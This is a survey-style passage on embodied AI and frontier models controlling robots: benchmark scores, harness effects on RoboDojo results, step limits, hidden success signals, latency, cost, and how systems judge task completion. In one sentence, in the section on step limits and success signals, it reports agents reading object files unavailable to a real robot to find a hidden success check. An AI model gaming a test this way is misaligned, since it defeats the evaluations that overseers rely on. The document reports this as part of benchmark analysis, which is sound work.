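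In *Vlaser*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their models with InternVL3, the model they built on. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 51.3 over 12 tests, against 22.3 for InternVL3, 34.2 for GPT-4o and 44.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Comparisons with frontier models depend heavily on who ran the test. Li and colleagues give GPT-5.4 a score of 10.4 on MindCube, while *ACE-Brain-0.5* gives it 45.3. On VSI-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 44.4 in the first paper and 17.6 in the second. On EmbSpatial, another spatial test, it scores 61.5 and 87.9. Differences in prompts, video sampling or the program that reads the answers could explain these gaps. The gaps are larger than many of the leads the developers claim, so a frontier model's score in a rival's table is weak evidence of what the model can do.

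A developer's choice of which tests to report can also determine which model appears to lead. In *ME-Brain-1.0*, the 9B RynnBrain 1.1 scored 67.2 on RefSpatial-Bench, while Li Auto's own larger model scored 63.4. On VABench-Point, another pointing test, RynnBrain scored 20.3 and Li Auto's model scored 75.4. Either the two tests measure quite different skills or one of them uses a format that RynnBrain handles badly.

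### The gap to people

On VSI-Bench, people scored 79.2 on a subset of 400 questions. The best model in the original evaluation scored 45.4, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a newer result of 59.8 for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. RynnBrain scored 75.0, about four points below the human score. However, its training data includes VSI-590K, a large collection of similar spatial questions, so its score may reflect training on this type of question more than general spatial understanding.

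The gap between people and models is wider on MMSI-Bench, where people answer 97% of questions correctly and the best proprietary model scored about 40% when the test came out. RynnBrain has since reached 52.0%, a little over a third of the way from chance to human performance.

Most static tests assume that every question has an answer, but a robot's users may ask questions that don't. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to write questions about videos of indoor scenes, as if speaking to a robot that had recorded them. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked the context needed for an answer. The researchers then built AbstainEQA, which pairs 1,636 unanswerable questions with 1,636 answerable ones. The table shows how often people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, recognised that a question had no answer.

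| Problem | Example from the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer requires physical action | "What is inside the box in the center of the living room?" | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| Several objects fit the description | "What is on the white cabinet?" | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| The video lacks the information | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| The question assumes something false | "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?" (there is no bear) | 39.7% | 94.2% |
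| The answer is a matter of taste | "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| All types | | 42.8% | 91.2% |

GPT-5 recognised 22.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1.0%. GPT-4o judged whether each reply counted as declining to answer, and its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with people's on a sample of 300. The two tested models date from 2025, but *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* still gave 42.8% as the best result from a frontier model in November 2026.

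Gemini erred almost entirely by answering questions it should have declined. In another run of the test, it recognised 44.1% of the unanswerable questions, and its precision implies that it wrongly declined only about 4% of the answerable ones. The weakest category, ambiguous references, matters most for a robot that takes orders. If a kitchen has two white cabinets and someone asks for the cup to go on "the white cabinet", a model that misses the ambiguity will choose one and may then report success.

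Simple remedies did not help much. When prompted to decline where appropriate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 75.9% of unanswerable questions instead of 28.6%, but it also declined so many answerable ones that its overall accuracy stayed near 60%. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-VL-32B declined, from 31.3% to 21.7%.

Fine-tuning raised the 7B model's accuracy from 59.6% to 86.5%, but the fine-tuned models hardly used the video. They had learned which words, such as "who", tend to appear in unanswerable questions. A version fine-tuned without any images also reached 86.5%, and a simple classifier that used only the words in each question reached 85.9%. A high score on a static test can therefore reflect the wording of the questions.

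### Whether better scores lead to better control

*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) surveys 160 robot benchmarks. It counts 43 that score predictions or generated output without any action, and only 4 that link such scores to success in action.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites only one study, *Vlaser*, for its statement that common embodied-reasoning tests did not track a robot's performance in action. Yang and colleagues started with InternVL3-2B and trained one copy on pointing, spatial questions and planning, a type of training that had raised the 2B model's average on the 12 static tests from 15.2 to 45.3. They then attached the same kind of action module to the original model and the trained copy, trained both on the same robot demonstrations, and ran the resulting policies in simulation. They also trained other copies on questions about images from the simulated robots'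 own cameras before training them on the demonstrations.

| Training before the robot demonstrations | WidowX arm, 4 tasks | Google robot, 3 tasks, familiar / varied scenes | Two-armed robot, 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond InternVL3-2B | 41.8% | 64.0% / 54.7% | 55.8% |
| Data suited to static tests | 43.2% | 68.7% / 51.3% | 54.5% |
| Questions about the robots' own views | 65.1% | 76.2% / 59.0% | 67.5% |

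Tripling the score on fixed-image tests barely changed the success rates, while questions about what the robots themselves saw raised all of them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the images in common tests look too different from what a robot sees.

The study used only one small model and no real robots. The robot-view questions came from the same simulators as the final tests, which gave policies trained on them an advantage. The averages also hide large changes on single tasks. After training on the data suited to static tests, success at putting a carrot on a plate rose from 42.9% to 60.8%, while success at putting an eggplant in a basket fell from 57.1% to 35.4%. The result is better evidence that there was no reliable benefit in this set-up than that there was no effect.

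A second study, *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), supports the *Vlaser* finding. It turned 24 vision-language models into action policies with one shared recipe that added less than 1% new parameters, then tested them in three simulators. Starting from a pretrained model always beat starting from scratch, but a model's general test scores predicted its success poorly. Kosmos-2, an older model, outperformed the stronger Qwen2.5-VL in some environments. Seven kinds of extra training, including pointing and questions about robot scenes, did not reliably improve control. The vision encoder was the main bottleneck, and teaching it about robot movements helped even when the researchers froze it afterwards. *Vlaser* also found gains from training that brought a model's vision closer to the robot's task.

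Part of the explanation may be that robot policies lose knowledge from the vision-language models they are built on. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) tested this with emojis, which are common in the data that trains vision-language models but absent from robot demonstrations. Policies that used a vision-language model only as a starting point transferred little of its knowledge to the task. Training on image-and-text data alongside the robot data worked better.

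### The developers' reply

Developers of embodied brain models argue that better grounding improves the policies trained from them. Their best evidence is the real-robot comparison between RynnBrain's policy and one trained from a general Qwen model. More than half of RynnBrain's lead came from one task, picking up spatulas with many-jointed hands, in which its policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and Qwen's in 10. On the other two tasks combined, RynnBrain's policy succeeded in 33 of 40 trials and Qwen's in 26, a difference that could be due to chance.

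This result is compatible with *Vlaser*. RynnBrain's training data includes robot recordings such as Open X-Embodiment, so the benefit may come from familiarity with robots' camera views rather than from the pointing skill that static tests measure. Li and colleagues did not test a version trained without those recordings.

Dang and colleagues also report that navigation models built on RynnBrain 1.0 beat those built on plain Qwen3-VL at every size they tried, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grounding either.

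*Embodied-R1.5* (2026) describes a robot policy made by attaching an action module to an embodied brain model, without the usual large-scale training on robot movements. The paper reports that this policy outperformed its rivals, and that without training on robot movements, π0.5 fell from 96.9% to 93.6% and another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, from 97.1% to 91.9%. This suggests that an embodied brain model can be a good starting point for a robot policy. But the policies have different backbones, so the comparison cannot show how much the embodied training contributed.

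Scores this close to 100% also leave little room to tell policies apart, and policies that earn them can still fail when the tasks change. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that policies with near-perfect scores on standard tests consistently failed when controlled changes to the tasks required them to reason.

All of this evidence concerns models that developers turned into action policies. A model that stays a planner passes its points and subtasks directly to other software, so its pointing accuracy should matter more. *Vlaser* provides a small check of this role with two of its 12 tests, in which a simulator carried out the model's decisions in household tasks. The 8B Vlaser model averaged 45.0 on those two tests, compared with 21.4 for its backbone. The extra training therefore seems to have helped, although it included planning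 examples from one of the two simulators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no such specialisation, averaged 66.4. On the other ten tests Vlaser averaged 52.5 and Claude 27.1, so choosing a planner by those scores would have meant picking the one that did worse in simulation.

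## How often the models succeed when they must act

In an interactive task, every mistake changes the scene for the next decision. *BrainMem* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner that had to clean a sponge. Each step it took was possible, but it kept turning the tap on and off and never put the sponge under the water.

### Simulated housework

EmbodiedBench is a set of simulated tests, including two for household planning, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat. The model chooses named actions such as "find a cup" and "pick up cup", and the simulator performs them, so the scores measure how well the model chooses steps and leave out most of the physical difficulty of carrying them out. Each test has 300 tasks in six groups of 50. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some general models completed, with and without the memory that Ma and colleagues added.

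| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o with BrainMem | 75.0 | 63.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BrainMem | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.7 | 58.7 |

The averages combine groups of tasks with very different success rates. On EB-Habitat, GPT-4o completed 86% of the basic tasks and 36% of those that test spatial understanding. The smaller GPT-4o mini completed 24% of all EB-ALFRED tasks but none of the 50 long ones. BrainMem stores recent actions, where objects turned up, and lessons from earlier tasks, so a model that uses it starts later tasks with experience that the same model without it lacks.

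Specialised models of that period did no better at this kind of work. Vlaser did much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on simulated household tasks, and ZTE's 32B EmbodiedBrain completed fewer than half of the tasks in its own simulator test.

Small models can do much better when ordinary software takes over part of the planning. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used open Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to explore rooms and record facts, such as which object was inside the fridge. A search program then built a plan from those facts and from formal rules about when each action is possible. The system completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks on VirtualHome and 90.3% to 97.8% on ALFWorld, two simulated household tests. Its 4B version beat a 27B model that chose each action directly, by 32 points on VirtualHome and 63 on ALFWorld. Most failures came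 from facts the model had missed or got wrong. The tests supplied the rules and formal goals, but in a real kitchen someone would first have to write the rules and translate each request into a formal goal.

### Specialised models on real robots

The RynnBrain policy succeeded in 52 of 60 real-robot attempts (87%). With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 93%. The policy had trained on demonstrations of all three tasks in the trials, so the results show little about how it would handle a new request. Li and colleagues ran their controlled comparisons on a two-armed Astribot-S1 and on a Tianji-Wuji system with many-jointed hands. They also deployed the policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid, outside those comparisons.

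*ACE-Brain-0.5* describes its model's navigation and manipulation as "competitive", which means that the model performs about as well as rival systems, but not necessarily that it is reliable. In simulated navigation, it reached its goal in about six out of ten attempts.

Both results concern models that control movement themselves. For a specialised model that only plans, the best evidence is still Google DeepMind's real-robot trial of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, in which 22% of subtasks failed. At that rate, a robot would complete five subtasks in a row only 29% of the time, assuming failures were independent and the robot never recovered from one. A planner therefore has to detect failures and retry to finish long jobs.

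### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

In September 2026, a general model took first place on RoboDojo, a leaderboard of trained robot policies, without being trained for its tasks. RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed tabletop station, divided into five groups. The overall success rate is the unweighted average of the five group rates. Many papers also report RoboDojo's "Score", which is higher because it gives partial credit for completed stages.

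Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra three camera views, the robot's joint positions and up to 100 model calls per attempt, but no depth measurements. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts, compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best of the 40 public policies. With the same software, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of attempts and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92% of a shorter run of 420, so the software alone does not explain Astra's result.

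The table compares Astra with DM0.5 and Tencent's Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA. Tencent presumably built its policy from its embodied brain model of the same name.

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (12 tasks) | 30.50% | 10.95% | 8.39% |
| Precision (8) | 4.00% | 16.75% | 8.00% |
| Long tasks (8) | 8.25% | 19.50% | 14.92% |
| Memory (6) | 38.67% | 47.44% | 12.11% |
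| Open-ended (8) | 31.00% | 2.08% | 0.58% |
| Average of the groups | 22.48% | 19.34% | 8.80% |

Astra lost to DM0.5 in three of the five task groups but won overall because the policies could hardly do the open-ended tasks. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while no policy exceeded 0.7%. In a tile game, Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's but completed none of its 50 attempts, while the best policy succeeded in 90%.

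Zhang and colleagues also gave Astra a description of each task and its scoring stages, drawn from RoboDojo's wiki. They did not rerun the policies with these descriptions, which could explain some or all of a three-point lead but could hardly explain the gap on open-ended tasks.

Astra has also beaten trained policies on other simulated suites with a fairly narrow range of tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives its success rate as 66.3% on RoboLab-120, where the best leaderboard policy had 51.0%, and 62.0% on LADDER, a test of long manipulation tasks where systems with learned policies reached at most 29.6%.

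### Broader tests

Scores fall sharply when a test covers more kinds of robot and task. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines 84 simulated tasks from 20 earlier projects, covering manipulation, walking, driving and flight. Astra, the best of the five models tested, completed 16 tasks (19.0%). On 63 of the tasks, all five models failed, and Astra failed all 11 locomotion tasks. Yang and colleagues found that the models could often write good programs for finding objects or calculating distances, but then lost hold of an object or kept repeating a movement that had no effect.

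The same system's success rate can vary widely between test suites. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a terminal on a simulated robot's computer, with documentation and a few basic tools. It succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on CaP-Bench, which has seven manipulation tasks, and 87.0% on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the positions and instructions of familiar tabletop tasks. It succeeded in 28.1% of attempts on unfamiliar, multi-part kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365.

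Newer models appear in five other papers from October and November 2026: *WorldLeague*, *Embodied First Exam*, *AgentRoboCritic*, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* and *Gym-Anything for Robotics*.

| Source | Tasks | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| *WorldLeague* | 59, including navigation, memory and rearranging objects | Claude Fable 5.2: 12; Sol (OpenAI): 8; Astra: 7; the policies GR00T and π0.5: 3 each |
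| *Embodied First Exam* | 456 core tests | Gemini 4 Argon: 24% to 29%, depending on the harness |
| *AgentRoboCritic* | 264 that all the models attempted | Claude Opus 5.5: 29.2%; Claude Fable 5.2: 28.4% |
| *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* | 182 manipulation tasks | Gemini 4 Argon: 44% |
| *Gym-Anything for Robotics* | 25 easier tasks from its RoboWorld test | GPT-6 Astra: 24%; GPT-6.1 Terra: 12% |

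These scores cannot be used to rank the models, because the tasks and harnesses differ. *WorldLeague* ran each task only once, so Fable's five-goal lead over Astra could shrink or vanish in a second run. Its results are still evidence that the general models do better than the trained policies. Together, the 13 systems achieved only 16 different goals.

A model can understand a task and still be far from completing it, as when Gemini 4 Argon tried to plug in a charger. The plug's angle was off by 4 degrees, within the 11 allowed, but its position was off by 16 centimetres, and the task allowed only half a centimetre. Robots with many joints are even harder to control. On the full RoboWorld test, the three frontier models that *Gym-Anything for Robotics* evaluated completed no tasks. On the easier tasks, the only success with a humanoid was Claude Opus 5.5 kicking a football while the robot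 was falling over.

### From 22% to 85% with the same model

The harness and the hints a model is given can affect its success rate as much as the choice of model. Since September, several groups have rerun GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, with success rates from 22% to 85%.

Much of the change came from letting Astra write programs. In the first evaluation, each model call produced one new target for the grippers. PyRUA-Lean, the harness in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), has Astra write short Python programs that can check a condition or retry a movement without another model call. Auriga, described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), accepts both programs and direct commands, and stops the arm if a movement strays too far from its preview. *HexaShell* (2026) adds tools, including one that outlines an object described in words.

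Other studies kept closer to direct control but gave the model more information or more time. Examples are *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). The table combines their results with others that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collected.

| Set-up | Success | What Astra had to work with |
|---|---|---|
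| Zhang and colleagues | 22.48% | One target per call; a description of each task and its scoring |
| Zhou and colleagues | 26.92% | Direct commands; a tool that asked the simulator whether the task was complete |
| Reused experience | 37.82% | The same task descriptions, experience from practice scenes, more reasoning |
| Tool library, official evaluation | 46.9% | Tools made mostly for the benchmark's own tasks |
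| PyRUA-Lean, official evaluation | 50.35% | Short Python programs |
| Auriga | 57.74% | Programs or direct commands, with previews |
| *HexaShell*, general tools | 69.9% | No input specific to the tasks |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | 81.9% | Demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps |
| *HexaShell*, with guidance | 85.0% | General tools and about a page of guidance per task |

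Hints explain only part of the rise. HexaShell reached 69.9% without any, while the original 22.48% included a description of every task, so better tools must account for most of that difference. Hints then added 15 points, and some were quite specific. For example, one hint for the T-shaped block was to find the target by its colour. HexaShell's developers also ran both evaluations themselves on test layouts that anyone can inspect, so they could have unintentionally fitted their tools to those layouts.

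Programs also removed much of the policies' advantage in precision. PyRUA-Lean succeeded in 38.25% of precision attempts, compared with 4.00% for Astra under direct control and 16.75% for DM0.5. Auriga succeeded on all 30 test cases with the programs and on 19 without them.

Another result near the top of this range conflicts with other figures in the same paper. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports an average of 84.42% over five equally weighted task groups, for programs that stay fixed during the test. It also reports 41.17%, 74.00% and 56.00% for three of the groups. Even if the other two scored 100%, the average would be 74.2%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

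The best harness for one model can be a poor choice for another. On *Embodied First Exam*, Astra solved 34% of the core tests in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 22% in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. Gemini 4 Argon solved 29% in Codex and 24% in Google's own Antigravity. This may be partly because Antigravity ends the session when Gemini's content filter blocks a reply, while Codex resends the request.

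Extra tools can lower a model's success rate. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a test in which a fixed set of skills raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 11% to 63% but lowered Astra's from 92% to 61%. When Astra could decide whether to use each skill, its rate recovered to 85%.

With a good harness, cheaper models can also catch up with an expensive model in a basic harness. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with downloadable weights, and obtained a RoboDojo Score of 31.39, compared with 28.97 for Astra in the first evaluation. Better software has since raised Astra's Score considerably, so the difference between these two results reflects the harnesses more than the models.

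### Step limits and success signals

RoboDojo gives each task a limited number of control steps, the short intervals into which the simulator divides movement. The OpenRUA Team, which is separate from Chu and colleagues' project of the same name, recalculated one system's success rate under that limit. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that the rate fell from 47.1% to 1.0%, because 97 of the system's 99 successes had come after the limit. These figures imply about 210 attempts.

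A longer limit is fair when testing whether a robot can do the job at all. A household robot might reasonably take ten minutes over a task that the benchmark stops after one. But the policies on the leaderboard had to finish within the official limit, so a system that ignores it cannot be said to have beaten them. The 81.9% result has the same problem, because the system was allowed up to ten times as many steps.

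The benchmark also helps the model decide when to stop, which a robot at work would have to do by itself. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* explains that RoboDojo ends an attempt as soon as its success check passes. The model doesn't need to recognize that it has finished, and it can't knock the cup over afterwards. Some harnesses give the model the result of the check more directly. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), the model can submit "done", and if the simulator's check fails, it continues with whatever budget remains, so a wrong report carries little penalty.

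The OpenRUA Team measured the effect of hiding this signal. On 50 attempts across 10 RoboDojo tasks, one system's average Score fell from 83.2 to 63.5 when its tools no longer revealed success, and another's fell from 42.0 to 26.1. The systems lost about 24% and 38% of their points because they had to decide for themselves when to stop, not because they became worse at moving objects.

Hiding the success signal from an agent that can write and run code takes some care. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which agents read object files that no physical robot could have read, and found a hidden success check within a single session.

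The definition of success can inflate a system's score. The K1 harness with a Gemini model passed the simulator's check in 139 of 180 attempts (77.2%). When its developers made the gripper let go and checked again, 131 attempts (72.8%) still passed, while the other eight had passed only because the gripper was holding on.

### When the world keeps moving

Most of these simulations pause while the model computes its next action. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how this pause affects the results. They had eight vision-language models guide an agent through simulated city streets with pedestrians, vehicles, hazards and traffic signals. Each model received the view ahead and chose among short moves, turns and waits. A run was a "safe success" if the agent reached the destination without a collision, contact with a hazard or a traffic violation.

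Each model attempted the same 36 routes twice at the highest traffic density, once with the world paused while the model made decisions and once with the world running.

| | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Safe success | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per attempt | 3.31 | 40.68 |

Over 288 attempts in each condition, safe successes fell from 57 to 2, while the ordinary success rate rose slightly. In the condition where the world kept running, about 84% of collisions happened while the agent stood still waiting for the model. Those figures probably exaggerate the danger, because a real pedestrian would often walk around a stationary robot. But collisions during the agent's own movements also nearly doubled, from 3.31 to 6.38 per attempt, even though it took shorter steps. The image used for each decision was out of date by the time the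 agent moved.

At the highest reasoning setting, collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per attempt, and no attempt was both successful and safe. Claude Fable's progress per decision increased slightly, from 1.69 metres at the medium setting to 1.88 metres at the highest, but its response time grew from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. Across the eight models, response time multiplied by the number of decisions accounted for 93% of the differences in collisions.

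The penalty is smaller for slower or less crowded work, because a cup on a shelf, unlike a cyclist, stays in place while the model plans. On 54 *Embodied First Exam* tests that involve moving things, Astra solved 23 with the world paused and 17 with it running.

### Time and cost

When a model controls a real arm, the world cannot be paused. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could reliably pick up and place real objects without any demonstrations, but its success rate over all their tasks was 40%, and it never completed some of those with tight constraints. It chose unsafe grips, attempted movements that the arm could not make, and misaligned parts. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites another real-robot evaluation in which tasks took about 100 times as long as they would take a person, with most of that time spent on thinking.

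*RoboARCade* (2026) breaks down the cost over 22 tasks with five attempts at each. With camera images and depth measurements, Astra succeeded in 48.3% of attempts. A successful attempt took 65 gripper commands at about 26 seconds each, or 28 minutes, and cost $7.56 in model use. Including failures, the average attempt cost $13.89, which comes to about $29 per success. The same calculation gives about $90 for Claude Fable 5.1, which succeeded in 36.8% of attempts.

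Spending more on Astra improved its success rate only slightly. A more elaborate visual interface raised the rate from 48.3% to 49.8% and more than doubled the average cost, to $31.84. In a separate evaluation that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to extra-high improved its success rate from 72.7% to 74.5%, at 2.2 times the cost and 2.6 times the delay.

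Better scheduling may save more time than a faster model would. When Yuan and colleagues let their model keep reasoning while a tool was running, all five tasks they tried took less time. Swapping two T-shaped blocks took 12.5 minutes instead of 34.7. However, they ran each task only once and do not attribute all of the time saved to reasoning while tools run.

### Choosing between a specialised and a general model

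The main reasons to use a specialised model are speed, cost and control over where it runs. An owner can run ACE-Brain-0.5 or a small RynnBrain model locally, without a network connection or a fee for each call, and can train it further for its task. *RT-Safe* reports that training on recorded attempts cut collisions per 100 metres of progress to about a ninth of the rate with prompting alone. In a warehouse that repeats the same few tasks, a policy trained on demonstrations of those tasks is likely to be faster and cheaper than a frontier model, and perhaps more reliable.

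General models do better than trained policies on tasks nobody has prepared for. OpenVLA and π0, two trained policies, succeed in more than 90% of attempts on the standard LIBERO tabletop tests. In the LIBERO-PRO results that Chu and colleagues cite, their success rates fell to zero when the positions or instructions changed. Claude Opus 5, which had seen no demonstrations, reached 87.0%. Results on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks also favor general models.

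An owner may not have to choose between a trained policy and a frontier model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes systems that use both. In some, the trained policy does the routine work and calls the frontier model only when it needs help. In others, the frontier model writes skills in advance, which then run without it.

The RoboDojo leaderboard compares systems that produce movements, so its results don't show whether RynnBrain or ACE-Brain-0.5 would plan better than Astra. A fair test would have each model direct the same action policy on the same robot, with the same cameras, tools, hints, and limits on steps, time and money. Time spent on decisions would count, and only a verifier whose output the models couldn't see would determine when the task was complete. Google DeepMind came close to this design when it compared two planners directing one policy, but the general model it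 tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, not Astra.

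## How a robot system decides that a task is finished

When a robot is at work, its own software has to decide when to stop and what to report, because there is no hidden verifier. The software bases these decisions on camera images, sensor readings and messages from the robot's skills. Some systems let the planner choose "done" as its next action, and others add separate checks.

### A mug that misses the rack

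Suppose someone asks a robot to put the mugs in the dishwasher. The planner sends a command to place the last mug on the upper rack. The arm moves to the target, the gripper opens, the arm withdraws, and the skill returns "success". But the target was a few centimetres in front of the rack, and the mug is now lying on the open door.

The four questions that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* separates have different answers here.

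| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system accept the command? | The skill's reply to the call | Yes |
| Did the motion end? | Joint positions and controller status | Yes |
| Does the physical effect hold? | Where the mug is now, and what supports it | No |
| Is the user's wish met? | The state of all the mugs, compared with what the person wanted | No |

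A motion can end because the skill finished, failed or was cancelled, so knowing that it ended reveals little about where the mug is. The robot can also achieve the intended effect without doing what the person wanted. If the mug had landed on the rack the right way up, it would be in the dishwasher but would fill with dirty water. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore recommends that every verdict state which of the four questions it answers.

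### What a return code can establish

A return code is the status message that a skill sends when it ends. Producing it takes almost no extra work, because it usually depends on measurements that the controller already makes, such as joint positions and gripper width. In the dishwasher example, the code is correct because the arm did everything in the command, but it is not evidence of what happened to the mug.

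Some return codes give information about the physical effect of an action. For example, a gripper that has closed completely after a grasp is probably empty. But after a placement, the gripper is open whether the mug is on the rack or on the floor, so its position doesn't show whether the placement succeeded.

A missing return code can also mislead the planner. If no reply arrives before a time limit, the arm may still have finished the movement. If it has, a planner that repeats the command makes the robot do the movement twice. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends treating the outcome as unknown, then checking the status of the original call and viewing the scene again before any retry. It also puts a check of the physical effect after each movement, before the harness records progress.

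### When "done" is one of the planner's actions

SayCan ended a task by choosing "done" from its list of skills. ACE-Brain-0.5 navigates with four actions: forward, left, right and stop. It predicts each action, including "stop", from the instruction, the images and the history. Ending a task this way needs no extra model call, but it includes no separate check that the task is finished. If the history records that the skill placed the last mug successfully, "done" is a likely next output even when the latest image shows the mug on the door.

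Navigation tests give a rough measure of poor stopping, because they record both how often an agent stops close enough to its goal and how often it comes that close at any point. On one simulated test, *ACE-Brain-0.5* reports that the agent stopped close enough in 57.4% of attempts and came close enough at some point in 63.7%. So in about 6% of attempts, the agent reached the goal area but ended the attempt outside it.

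The gap was about 9 points for a version trained only on demonstrations. The developers narrowed it by adding corrected runs to the training data. In these runs, the model navigated until it stopped too early or strayed, and then a program that knew the route took over and completed it.

A planner may also never choose "done". *Robo-Harness K1* describes 60 attempts in which a Gemini model received only camera images, without the harness's perception tools. The model failed 50 of them. In 17 of the failures it declared an unfinished task done, and in 25 it used up all 1,200 steps.

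### Asking about an image or a video

A harness can also query a model directly about whether a step is finished. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which presents a Tencent model, gives an example in which a robot must put coffee capsules into a machine and then close a bin. The model receives a video of the work so far and must answer in one word whether the robot has finished grasping the capsules.

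The answer can take account of where the object is, unlike a return code. Getting it requires at least one more model call, and these calls already take up most of the time in many systems. In tests of *Robo-Harness K1*, they accounted for 77% of the time per attempt with Gemini and 83% with GPT-6 Astra.

The camera images may not show whether the task is finished. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, list hidden objects, poor lighting and ambiguous instructions among the difficulties, and note that most robots have several cameras whose views the model must combine. In the dishwasher example, a camera on the robot's head might show the mug overlapping the front of the rack, but not that it is lying on the door below. The wrist camera could show where the mug is, but only if it still points at the mug after the arm withdraws.

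A yes-or-no format makes this worse because it has no answer for "the image doesn't show". In an informal reading of a few wrong verdicts, *FailBench* (2026), a test of models as judges of robot work, found that the model often named the detail it was unsure about and then answered "success" anyway. A harness can easily allow a third answer that leads to another look or a question to the user, as *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends for inconclusive evidence.

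### Trained progress estimates

A progress estimate is a number for how far a task has come, used in place of a yes-or-no answer. To train ACE-Brain-0.5 to produce one, its developers turned RBM-1M, a large collection of robot recordings, into 505,000 samples. A typical sample contains an instruction and eight frames in order. The model learns to give each frame a whole number between 0 and 1,000, with a higher number meaning that the task is closer to completion. The developers write 0.124 as 124 so that the model doesn't use tokens on repeated zeros and decimal points. They also made samples that show two attempts at the same task, for which the model must name the one that made more progress.

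*ACE-Brain-0.5* reports the correlation between predicted and true progress, where 1 is the best possible score. The table compares the model with its backbone, Qwen3-VL, and with Robometer and RoboReward, two models trained to score robot progress.

| Model | Familiar settings | Familiar, with reversed videos | New settings | New, with reversed videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Brain-0.5 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
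| Robometer-4B | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

The standard recordings mostly show successful attempts, so a model can score well simply by giving later frames higher numbers. To test for this, ACE-Brain's developers added reversed copies of some videos, in which the robot appears to undo its work and the correct numbers fall. Qwen3-VL's score collapsed on these videos, while ACE-Brain's fell much less. This suggests that ACE-Brain follows the direction of the work, although its developers designed the test.

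These correlations don't measure how often the model is right about completion. Suppose true progress rises from 0 to 1,000 over eight frames, and a model predicts half of each number. The correlation is 1, but the model scores the finished task at 500. Someone also has to choose a threshold above which a task counts as done, and the correlation doesn't show how often tasks that score above it are unfinished.

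A near miss is especially hard to catch this way. Most of the dishwasher recording shows a normal placement, and the mug ends up close to where it should be. If the model scores the last frame at 930 and the threshold is 900, the system reports success.

Some progress checks require even less. *MotorMind* (2026), which connects general vision-language models to a robot arm, uses a prompt to check whether the change between two moments advances the current subgoal. Preparation counts, and the subgoal need not be complete. Carrying the mug towards the rack would therefore earn a "1", which is useful for deciding whether to continue but not for deciding whether to stop.

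### Google's figures for Gemini Robotics ER 2

Gemini Robotics ER 2 is still Google DeepMind's latest embodied brain model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer model in November, but that one is a vision-language-action model (VLA).

According to Google, a robot uses success detection to decide whether to try a step again or move on to the next one. ER 2 can judge continuous video as well as still images, which should help it catch a slip or a spill during a movement. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 detected success more accurately than the other models they compared, but they give the scores only in a chart. The Google DeepMind (2026) model card lists success detection as an intended use and refers to the same announcement for results.

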